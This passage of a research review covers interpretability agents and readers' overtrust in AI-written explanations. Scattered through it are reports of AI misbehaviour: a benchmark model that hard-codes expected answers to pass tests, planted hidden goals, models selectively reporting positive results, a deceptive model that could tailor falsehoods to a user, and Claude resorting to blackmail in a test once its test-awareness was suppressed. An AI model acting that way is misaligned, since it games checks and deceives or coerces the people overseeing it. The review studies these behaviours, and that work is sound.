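The other tools are a second attention viewer, a search of the research literature and a set of bias tests.

Nothing in this pipeline checks the final explanation against the tool's output. If the picture showed strong attention from "she" to "Maria", the orchestrator might write that the model has resolved the pronoun to Maria. The picture would not be enough to support that claim, because attention shows only where a head takes information from, and the picture covers a single sentence that the assistant wrote itself. Prasai and colleagues describe two use cases and report no evaluation, so nobody knows how often the explanations are right.

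An earlier assistant, *LLMCheckup* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024), leaves less freedom in the wording. One language model does a task such as fact-checking, interprets the user's questions about its answers and provides some of the explanations. It translates each question into a formal query. For example, the user might ask for the feature attributions of item 42, which estimate how much each input word contributed to the answer. The model first picks the attribution operation, then fills in the item number and the method in response to a second prompt. The software replaces operations that don't exist with the closest real one and removes item numbers that the user never mentioned. It then puts the result into a fixed template.

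A template prevents the model from embellishing a table of scores, but the content can still be false. One operation has the model justify its own answer in free text, and the template includes this justification unchecked.

Wang and colleagues tested the translation step on 119 questions. Their largest model, with 70 billion parameters, produced exactly the right query for 88% of them, compared with 42% for copying the query of the most similar example question. The assistant therefore usually runs the analysis the user asked for. The researchers also tested how well the models paraphrase inputs, but they didn't test the explanations, so the results don't show whether those are faithful. They left user studies, which others have run for similar systems, to future work.

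### Agents that design experiments

Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues built MAIA, the agent for image models, on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could process images (*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, 2024). To explain a neuron, MAIA writes short programs that call its tools. It often starts with the 15 images that activate the neuron most, then generates or edits images to test a guess. If the neuron responds to a dog in a bow tie, MAIA can try a child in a bow tie, or replace the bow tie with a plain shirt. To limit confirmation bias, it can also ask a new instance of GPT-4V to describe the images without access to the earlier experiments.

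Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 85 artificial neurons with known triggers, such as stripes or a dog that appears with a leash. Human judges compared pairs of labels with the true description. They preferred MAIA's label 73% of the time over one from an older one-pass labeller, and 53% of the time over one from a human expert.

Another experiment tested MAIA's conclusions by using them to improve an image classifier that had learned to recognise dog breeds partly by the background. MAIA examined 50 of the classifier's neurons and picked 22 that seemed to respond to the breed alone. A new classifier that used only these 22 was right 83.7% of the time on dogs with unfamiliar backgrounds, compared with 73.1% for the original and 70.5% for classifiers that used 22 of the 50 chosen at random. MAIA's conclusions about these neurons must have been largely correct for this to work. But Rott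 Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA needed human supervision because it was prone to confirmation bias and to drawing conclusions from too few examples.

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses experiments to label SAE features. GPT-5 reads the ten snippets that activate a feature most, proposes several explanations and writes a text to test each one. It then accepts, rejects or refines each explanation based on the feature's activation when the subject model processes the text. For one feature of Qwen3-4B, Neuronpedia's label was English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that the feature was inactive on both, and narrowed the label to "can't". Another label was about locks in computer code, and SAGE confirmed that the feature was inactive on a sentence about a door lock.

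Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's one-pass method on ten features from each of 12 layers across three models, with GPT-5 as the explainer for both. Average generative accuracy was 0.30 with Neuronpedia's method and 0.59 with SAGE. The correlation between simulated and real activations improved less, from 0.64 to 0.71. The gain in generative accuracy probably overstates the improvement, because SAGE accepts an explanation when a text written from it activates the feature, which is almost exactly what generative accuracy measures. The gain in correlation is better evidence that the experiments helped, though it comes from only 120 features.

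### Agents that explain circuits

A circuit is a group of components that together carry out a task. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested whether an agent can explain what each component of a known circuit does. They used 84 small models that researchers had trained to follow known programs, so the correct explanation of all 163 components was known. For example, one model calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Given "c", "x", "a", it returns 0, 1/2, 1/3. One component detects each "x", and another uses these detections to compute the fraction.

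The HyVE agent observes a component, forms a hypothesis and tests it by changing activations. For example, if a component detects the letter "x", replacing its activation at another letter with its activation at an "x" should change the output as if that other letter were an "x". HyVE tries up to three hypotheses per component. It then assigns the component one of five role types, describes what it does, and infers the task of the whole circuit.

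| Model running HyVE | Correct type of role | Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | Correct task | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The first column is less impressive than it looks, because 72 of the 163 components are "mappers" and always answering "mapper" would be right 44% of the time. The descriptions are a harder test. Two language models graded them, and the lower grade counted. To check these grades, two people graded a sample of 68 descriptions. Agreement between the people and the language models, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.76 for the descriptions and 0.80 for the inferred tasks, which is good enough to take the grades seriously.

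GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code failed. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, the share of tasks inferred correctly fell by only 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. An agent can often guess the right answer without a causal test, so a correct answer is weak evidence that it ran one.

Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed sequence of steps. It inferred the task as accurately as HyVE did (77%), but it changed activations to test its ideas in only 15 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation alone, and in the remaining four it never loaded the model and guessed the task from the example inputs and outputs.

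The ranking also changed on a real circuit, which Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. Human judges rated Claude's descriptions correct for eight of the circuit's ten components, GPT-5.4's for six, and Gemini's for only one, although Gemini had inferred the most tasks correctly on the small models.

### What happens when the answer is already published

Researchers often evaluate an agent by checking whether it reaches the same conclusions as a published study. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) did this for six published circuit analyses and found that the scores were hard to interpret. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, could use the logit lens, look at attention patterns and perform *activation patching*, which replaces a component's output with its output on a different prompt. GPT-5 judged which published descriptions each of the agent's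 explanations matched. The agent did fairly well, but so did a one-shot version in which Claude explained a fixed set of results without running any experiments of its own.

One problem was that Claude had already memorised some of the answers. The best-known circuit, in GPT-2 small, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude directly about this circuit, it listed the attention heads by layer and number, along with their published roles. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorised the circuit. Claude's memorisation would have been easy to miss, because during the analysis Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, mostly didn't use the published terms, and got some heads wrong. For some other circuits, it showed no memory of the study but could guess a similar mechanism.

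To find out how much Claude relied on its memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results. They shuffled each result and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

$$(1 - \alpha) \times \text{original} + \alpha \times \text{shuffled}.$$

Accuracy fell substantially, but only when $\alpha$ was above 0.7. The fall shows that Claude used the evidence, at least in part, because noise would make little difference if Claude were only reciting what it remembered. The steady accuracy at moderate noise could come from memory or from a pattern that was still detectable. For example, suppose the lens gives "Mary" a probability of 0.60, and shuffling gives that 0.60 to "store" and 0.01 to "Mary". At $\alpha = 0.7$, "Mary" gets 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.01 ≈ 0.19 and "store" gets at least 0.42. A single result like this would be misleading, but over many prompts the right name would keep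 appearing while the wrong tokens varied.

The published explanations were also an imperfect standard. One study described a head in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that reported this accurately would lose points for disagreeing with the study.

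Finally, a score based on conclusions doesn't measure how the agent reached them. For the circuit that predicts "Mary", the agent tested whether a head was specific to giving by trying a sentence in which Sarah talks to someone in a park. The one-shot version couldn't run tests like this, but it received about the same score. An unfamiliar circuit has no published answer to check the agent's conclusions against, so anyone relying on the agent there needs to know whether it runs sensible tests.

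### Evaluating agents without a published answer

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that doesn't use human explanations. If an agent puts two attention heads in the same group because they do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the subject model's predictions. They swap separately the weights that determine where a head attends (KQ) and those that determine what it writes to the residual stream (OV). The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is

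$$\text{dist}(h_1, h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right),$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far each swap moves the model's next-token probabilities.

A good grouping has small distances within groups and large distances between them. The *silhouette score* measures this for each head as $(b - a)/\max(a, b)$, where $a$ is the head's average distance to its own group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group. A head with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.4$ scores 0.75, and swapping the two values gives −0.75.

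On five circuits, average scores ranged from −0.28 to −0.18 for random groupings, from −0.13 to 0.07 for the agent's, and from 0.02 to 0.21 for the published ones. The agent's groups are better than chance but usually looser than the published ones. The test, which Haklay and colleagues present as a proof of concept, covers only the grouping. An agent could group two heads correctly but describe both wrongly, or it could have memorized the right groups from a paper.

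Khan and colleagues reduced the risk of an agent answering from memory by using models built from known programs. They left out two versions of the "Mary" task because an agent might remember the published circuit, and they took their Llama circuit from a study published after the reported training cutoffs of the models they tested. Researchers can also plant a behaviour in a model and see whether the agent finds it, as in Anthropic's audit for a planted goal. But *Would this change your answer?* warns that results can vary greatly with the method used to train the behaviour, and may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

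For agents already in use, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests having experts review a random sample of explanations, perhaps 5%, without knowing which ones automatic checks have flagged. It also recommends repeating the analysis with different explainers, testing the system with features constructed to fool it, and reporting the system's estimated error rate with every finding. Repeating the analysis would catch unstable answers, but not a mistake that all the explainers share, for example because they all remember the same published explanation.

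### Errors that an agent adds to those of its tools

An agent can choose the wrong tool. In KnowThyself's second use case, a user asks whether a model shows gender bias in how it answers questions. The assistant chooses a test of how favourably the model writes about different groups when it completes a sentence. A model could pass that test and still give men and women different career advice. Default settings can cause similar mistakes. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) includes the instructions for an agent whose feature-finding tool uses layer 0 by default. Features in that layer mostly reflect individual tokens, so an agent that kept the default might wrongly conclude that the model has no feature for a more abstract concept.

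Agents also neglect tools that would help. *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of models with hidden behaviours, gave an agent a tool that has the subject model continue a piece of text, but in two thirds of the runs the agent never used it. The agent found one group of behaviours only about 15% of the time, although the tool reliably revealed them when software supplied it with varied inputs. On some models, adding a tool that steers the subject model towards honesty even lowered the agent's success rate by 11 percentage points.

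Even with the right tool, an agent can misread the output. Gemini did poorly on the Llama circuit largely because it treated lens readings as proof of cause. If the lens shows the right sum at a late component, that component may only carry the answer, and removing it may change nothing. An agent can also miss the significance of what it finds. One model in *AuditBench* had learned to write code that passes tests by hard-coding the expected answers. Active SAE features about the input and output formats of programming problems were a useful clue, but *AuditBench* notes that finding such evidence is easier than identifying the behaviour from it.

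Selective reporting is harder for a user to notice. MAIA chooses which results to record, and Barez and colleagues cite evidence that language models sometimes report only the positive ones. Suppose an agent runs 14 independent tests of a false hypothesis, and each has a 5% chance of seeming to support it. The chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.95^{14}$, or about 51%. If the report includes only supporting results, the hypothesis will look well supported. Similarly, when all three of HyVE's hypotheses about a component fail, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation, and a summary could easily omit the word "tentative". Khan and colleagues want failed and incomplete experiments to remain visible for this reason.

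An agent can also present something it remembers as a discovery. The one-shot system described the behaviour of one head in the "Mary" circuit as a "name mover" pattern, the term from the original paper. That description may well be correct for GPT-2 small. But if fine-tuning had changed what the head did, the agent might give the same explanation and cite whichever results seemed to fit.

### A model that teaches its user

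In most of these systems, one model studies another. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) argues that the subject model should help people understand it. In *agentic interpretability*, the model takes the initiative in a conversation over several turns, keeps track of what the user knows, and uses this to help the user better understand how it works. The paper contrasts this with *inspective* methods, which examine the model's internals without its help.

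Kim and colleagues base their case on a comparison with teaching. A teacher can notice a misunderstanding and try again, but whoever gives a single explanation has to guess what the reader already knows. Teaching would matter most if models develop concepts that people lack. Researchers have already taught chess grandmasters some concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program that plays better than any human. Kim and colleagues imagine a version that could talk, find the limits of a player's understanding and set puzzles just beyond them. They fear that without such help, people will understand less and less of what models can do.

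Evaluating this would be difficult because the user's replies shape the explanation, so no two conversations are the same. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of users for some tests, and measuring whether people get better at tasks such as debugging a model. However, Jacovi and Goldberg's random highlights illustrate that people can do better at a task with explanations unrelated to the model's reasoning.

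The main objection is that the model may be deceptive. Knowing what the user believes helps a model explain, but it would also help a deceptive model choose falsehoods the user would accept. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their approach depends on the model's cooperation, and that inspective methods may be better for high-stakes uses such as looking for hidden goals. They argue that the approach is worth pursuing while most models are still largely cooperative.

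They also offer a partial reply, which they call "open-model surgery". Researchers would talk to the model while switching off connections or amplifying activations, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its answers consistent with whatever the interventions revealed, and a long conversation would give it many chances to make a mistake.

This is a thought experiment, and Kim and colleagues report no test of it. Contradictions could expose some lies, but consistency wouldn't prove an explanation true, because an honest model can be consistently wrong about its own workings. The interventions would provide most of the evidence, and they could be used just as well to check an explanation from any other source.

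## When readers trust an explanation too much

*Overtrust* means relying on an explanation more than its accuracy warrants. Asking readers how much they trust an explanation can't detect it, because a right explanation deserves trust. Researchers have to compare how often readers rely on right explanations with how often they rely on wrong ones:

$$R_{\text{right}} = \frac{\text{right explanations accepted}}{\text{all right explanations}}, \qquad R_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{\text{wrong explanations accepted}}{\text{all wrong explanations}}.$$

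Suppose readers judge ten right and ten wrong feature labels, written either as short phrases or as polished paragraphs. These results are invented:

| | Short phrases | Polished paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Wrong labels accepted | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Correct judgements | 13 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

In a survey, readers would say they trust the paragraphs much more, but they judge them slightly less accurately. The problem is worse when most explanations are wrong. About 24% of the specific details in NLA descriptions from Claude Opus 4.6 were true. If readers accepted those details at the same rates as they accepted the paragraphs, they would accept about 22 true details and 53 false ones out of every 100.

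### Studies of people who read interpretability results

No published study seems to have measured overtrust in written descriptions of neurons, features, lens readouts or NLA outputs, though researchers do recruit people to grade such descriptions. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used crowdworkers to compare five methods of explaining neurons in vision models. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 participants named what two features of a vision SAE respond to and predicted the features' activity on images. He et al. trained an explainer on Neuronpedia labels and gave three annotators a label and two texts, asking which text activated the feature. These tests measure how good a label is, but not whether readers would reject a bad one.

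The closest study is a trial of DECODE, the tool for finding bad labels. Kim and colleagues had three interpretability researchers each spend about two hours judging the labels of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. The researchers saw the activating snippets, a summary of the labels from three explainers, and the labels' scores. Two of them always looked for a pattern in the snippets before reading the summary. The third read the summary first, and it influenced what they looked for. For one feature, the summary was the word "missing", and this researcher rejected the labels after finding few matches in the snippets. A closer look at the snippets turned up paraphrases such as "citation omitted", so the labels were right.

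The same thing happened with two more features. The researcher read the explanation first, took it too literally, and so trusted it too little.

The experts also accepted explanations less readily than an automatic rule based on the scores did. Kim and colleagues compared both with reference answers that one of them had prepared with help from Claude Opus 4.8. Of the features with no coherent pattern, the rule classified 58% as well explained and 10% as patternless. Across their sessions, the experts identified 67% to 87% of these features as patternless. However, the experts were three specialists who knew they were looking for faults, so other readers may behave quite differently.

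Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, tested ordinary users with a chart instead of sentences. Participants wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. The software compared the model's activations on these instructions with directions for traits such as empathy and sycophancy, and displayed the predicted personality as a circular chart. Users who saw the chart trusted the chatbot more than users who didn't, but both groups revised their instructions in much the same way. Participants' expectations were also wrong for 11 of 15 traits when judged against the activations. This comparison treats the activations as correct, so the study can't show how much trust the chart deserved.

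### When the explanation itself is wrong

Other evidence comes by analogy from research on simpler models, such as those that assess loan applications. A common tool there is SHAP, which gives each input, such as the applicant's income, a score for how much it contributed to the prediction. (This research calls the inputs "features", but they have nothing to do with SAE features.)

Even trained people can accept false explanations of this kind. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicts whether someone has a high income, with charts from SHAP or another interpretability tool. They had planted six common problems. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike at that age. Participants noticed an average of 2.5 problems, yet rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out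 of 7. One participant didn't know why 38 should matter but concluded that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense".

Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw scrambled charts that showed the least important inputs as the most important and vice versa. This group was as confident as the others that the explanations were reasonable. One of them concluded from the scrambled charts that a person's education, job, marriage and race pointed to a high income, and said this "makes actual sense".

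The scrambling made participants less confident that the model was reasonable, but few in either group voiced any suspicion, and most thought the model was ready to use. Unlike the first 11, the survey participants couldn't explore the data themselves, so the scrambling would have been harder for them to detect.

This is probably the best available parallel to a false feature label, because the explanation was wrong and readers could have noticed. A label may be even easier to accept, since readers don't have to come up with the interpretation themselves.

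### Turning scores into stories

In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 turn SHAP scores into short narratives. In a survey, 66 people without data science training judged the narratives convincing in 93.2% of their ratings, and 36 data scientists did so in 77.8% of theirs.

The narratives also improved comprehension. Another 68 people answered questions about a credit model, sometimes with a narrative and sometimes with a SHAP chart:

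| Question | Correct with narrative | Correct with chart |
|---|---|---|
| Which summary explains the decision? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would a change in two inputs affect it? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% | 61.7% |

The first two differences are statistically significant. The first may be so large partly because GPT-4 was prompted to end each narrative with a summary, which is what the question required. The second is better evidence of real understanding. On a fourth question, participants made their own credit decisions, and 44.1% of these matched the model's with either format.

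These results don't show whether readers would notice a false narrative. One printed example says a loan applicant lives in "their own house", although the table of inputs lists them as renting. Five of the data scientists objected that the narratives made assumptions that might be wrong. One described a narrative as "postulating beyond the facts".

Another survey, of 82 people, suggests that such assumptions may matter little to readers. In one example, an image classifier mistook a lighthouse for a missile, and blurring a cloud in the picture changed its answer. When told about the effect of blurring the cloud, GPT-4 wrote a story in which it resembled the trail of a missile launch. Without that information, GPT-4 wrote that the lighthouse had the long shape of a missile. Across six images, respondents found the stories based on the evidence at least as convincing as their own 75.4% of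 the time, compared with 66.8% for the stories written without it.

Some later systems check the narratives automatically. In *Explingo* (2024), GPT-4o writes a narrative from the SHAP scores, and a second component grades the narrative's quality. But *How good is my story?* (2024) points out that assumptions added by the language model can't be checked against the SHAP scores. The same problem arises when an explainer turns "river", "Budapest" and "Danube" into an account of how a model reasoned.

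In a newer experiment, reported in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts from several explanation tools, with and without text by GPT-5.6 Sol. The text raised their sense of understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. The increase in ratings was largest among people with the least experience of such charts. Truss and colleagues didn't measure whether participants understood the charts correctly, so it's unclear whether the extra trust was deserved.

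### Relying on wrong advice

Conversation can make an explanation even more persuasive. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people each judged ten loan applications. They first decided alone, then could change their answer after seeing advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. One group received only the advice. The other groups could also explore explanations through a dashboard or one of three chat assistants.

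He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju looked separately at cases in which the advice was right and the participant's first answer was wrong, and at the reverse:

| What came with the advice | Switched to right advice | Kept a right answer despite wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.35 | 0.57 | 62% |
| Dashboard | 0.50 | 0.29 | 65% |
| Chat with fixed options | 0.60 | 0.23 | 67% |
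| Same chat, referring to the user's own reasons | 0.52 | 0.26 | 64% |
| Chat run by GPT-4 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 63% |

Every kind of explanation made people more likely to abandon a right answer. This effect was largest with the GPT-4 assistant, and significantly larger than with the dashboard. The assistant's users also had the poorest grasp of which inputs mattered most to the system. The only reliable benefit was that users of the chat with fixed options accepted right advice more often than people without explanations. Gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups.

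Each participant received only about three pieces of wrong advice, so the individual scores are coarse. The researchers added the GPT-4 group after registering their plan. A bigger limitation here is that the explanations came from standard tools and may have described the system accurately, even though its advice was wrong. The study therefore shows that explanations can make people trust a system too much, which is slightly different from showing that people trust false explanations.

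The length of an explanation can have a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people estimate the probability that a language model's answers were right. In the main comparison, the answers to some questions were only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", while others included a short or long justification. Longer justifications made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The probability that they rated a random right answer higher than a random wrong one was 0.54 with long justifications and 0.57 with none, where guessing would give 0.5.

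In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 308 people and found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. By default, an NLA description is several paragraphs long, so its length alone could make it more convincing than a lens's list of tokens.

An explanation can sometimes make readers more selective about when they trust a model. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) describes eight people who used a model that detects fake reviews. All eight were confused when shown only the words that had influenced the detector. When a language model suggested broader patterns behind those words, the participants compared the patterns with their own reasoning and relied on the detector more selectively. Eight people are too few to estimate an effect, but the result suggests that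 an explanation is more useful when readers question it than when they treat it as the final answer.

### "Claude's thoughts" in public

Most people learn about interpretability results from announcements and news articles, which simplify the explanation further. Anthropic's paper on NLAs has "Explanations of LLM Activations" in its title, while the company's public post is called "Turning Claude's thoughts into text" and describes activations as numbers that "encode Claude's thoughts".

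"Thoughts" is a reasonable shorthand for information that a model uses without writing it down, and there is experimental evidence that models do this. But the title leaves out the verbalizer, which can invent details. The post mentions this, but a reader who sees only the title has no reason to expect it.

Quantum Zeitgeist's *Anthropic’s Natural Language Autoencoders Decode Claude’s Internal Thoughts as Text* goes further and calls the method "directly reading" Claude's thoughts. It also reports that two Claude models "appeared to underreport the frequency of safety testing". This seems to garble a different finding, that NLA descriptions sometimes mentioned a test when the model's own writing didn't.

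*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Jacobian-lens paper of July 2026, caused more confusion because it borrows a theory of human consciousness. According to global workspace theory, people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many of its systems at once. The paper presents evidence that some of Claude's representations have a similar role. The model can report them, control them on request and use them in reasoning. Philosophers call this kind of availability *access consciousness*. The term describes how information is used, and the paper takes no position on how access consciousness relates to subjective experience.

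Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the accompanying post for the public, uses more familiar language. It says that when one of these patterns is active, the model has the linked word "on its mind". The paper opens by comparing the mind to an ocean and promises a window into a model's "thought processes", so the comparison between models and minds didn't start with journalists.

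Bergmann (2026), in *What Anthropic’s J-space research means for the future of AI*, an article for IBM, says that both supporters and critics frequently read the research as a claim that Claude is conscious. He describes the actual claim as an analogy between some of Claude's internal patterns and one model of conscious thought. Wallstreetcn's *Claude的脑子里，也长出了一块「意识」* has a headline that means "A piece of 'consciousness' has grown in Claude's brain too", but its summary attributes to Anthropic the view that real AI consciousness is still far away. Both the headline and the summary make stronger claims than the paper, which takes a neutral position.

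Huxiu's *Anthropic研究发现Claude内部自发组织出类人类意识机制的结构* (2026) blames Anthropic's presentation. It acknowledges that the paper separates the two kinds of consciousness, but argues that the title, the theory and the choice of experiments suggest that Claude has an inner life, which is good marketing. It says this drew attention away from a more important result. In a blackmail test, the lens showed that Claude had recognized the situation as a test before it replied, and Claude did resort to blackmail when researchers suppressed that representation.

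Huxiu offers no evidence about Anthropic's motives, and nobody seems to have tested whether phrases such as "Claude's thoughts" increase readers' trust. Still, the coverage is evidence that a disclaimer in a long paper doesn't reliably reach the public.

### Which ways of presenting explanations help?

Linking to the evidence has the best support as a way to reduce overtrust. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports an experiment in which 208 people checked facts with an AI system's help. Participants rated the underlying documents as the most useful information, whether or not they also saw an explanation. Those who said they relied more on the AI tended to use its explanations, while those who said they relied on it less tended to use the documents.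 Careful people may be more likely to read the documents, so this doesn't prove that reading them made people more careful.

These sources were ordinary documents. Snippets for a feature label are almost as easy to read, and Neuronpedia already shows them with its labels. An NLA description is harder to support with a source. Readers could catch an invented quotation by following a link to the input text, but a link to the activation would show them thousands of numbers they couldn't interpret.

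After their trial, Kim and colleagues recommend that tools such as DECODE show the evidence before the explanation, so that users form their own view first. This is sensible for experts but may not be enough for other readers. In the loan experiment, everyone had to answer before seeing the AI's advice, and many still abandoned correct answers. Having the chat assistant refer to users' own reasons didn't significantly help either.

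The evidence for showing scores beside labels is much weaker. Of the three DECODE experts, one ignored the scores, one said they had little influence, and one looked at them but never changed a judgement because of them. Less experienced readers might trust scores too much. Truss and colleagues cite a study in which people with and without an AI background trusted numerical explanations more than was warranted. A fuzzing score of 0.84 looks precise, and few readers would know that a rule that counts marks could score higher.

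Steyvers and colleagues found that people rated answers as less likely to be correct when they began with "I am not sure". To estimate the benefit of matching the wording to the model's confidence, they kept only the cases where the two already matched, using token probabilities to measure confidence. In those cases, people's ratings were closer to the model's real accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But this was a simulation based on existing responses, and people's own answers to the questions didn't become more accurate.

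The method also needs a measure of confidence that tracks accuracy, and NLAs don't have a well-tested one for individual claims. A possible starting point is to check whether a claim recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. A warning on every page, such as "this description may contain errors", wouldn't help readers decide which claims to doubt, though it would be easier to add.

Showing readers a text that fits a feature's label but doesn't activate the feature is promising but untested. The nearest evidence comes from an experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, in which people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. For the neuron that GPT-4 labelled "days of the week", the text could be the sentence containing "Thursday" that didn't activate it. One of the DECODE experts wanted to go further and type in new text to see whether the feature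 activated.

Researchers could test these remedies with labels they already know to be right or wrong. They would show some readers the label alone and others the label with a link, a score, a warning or a counterexample, then count how many right and wrong labels each group accepts.
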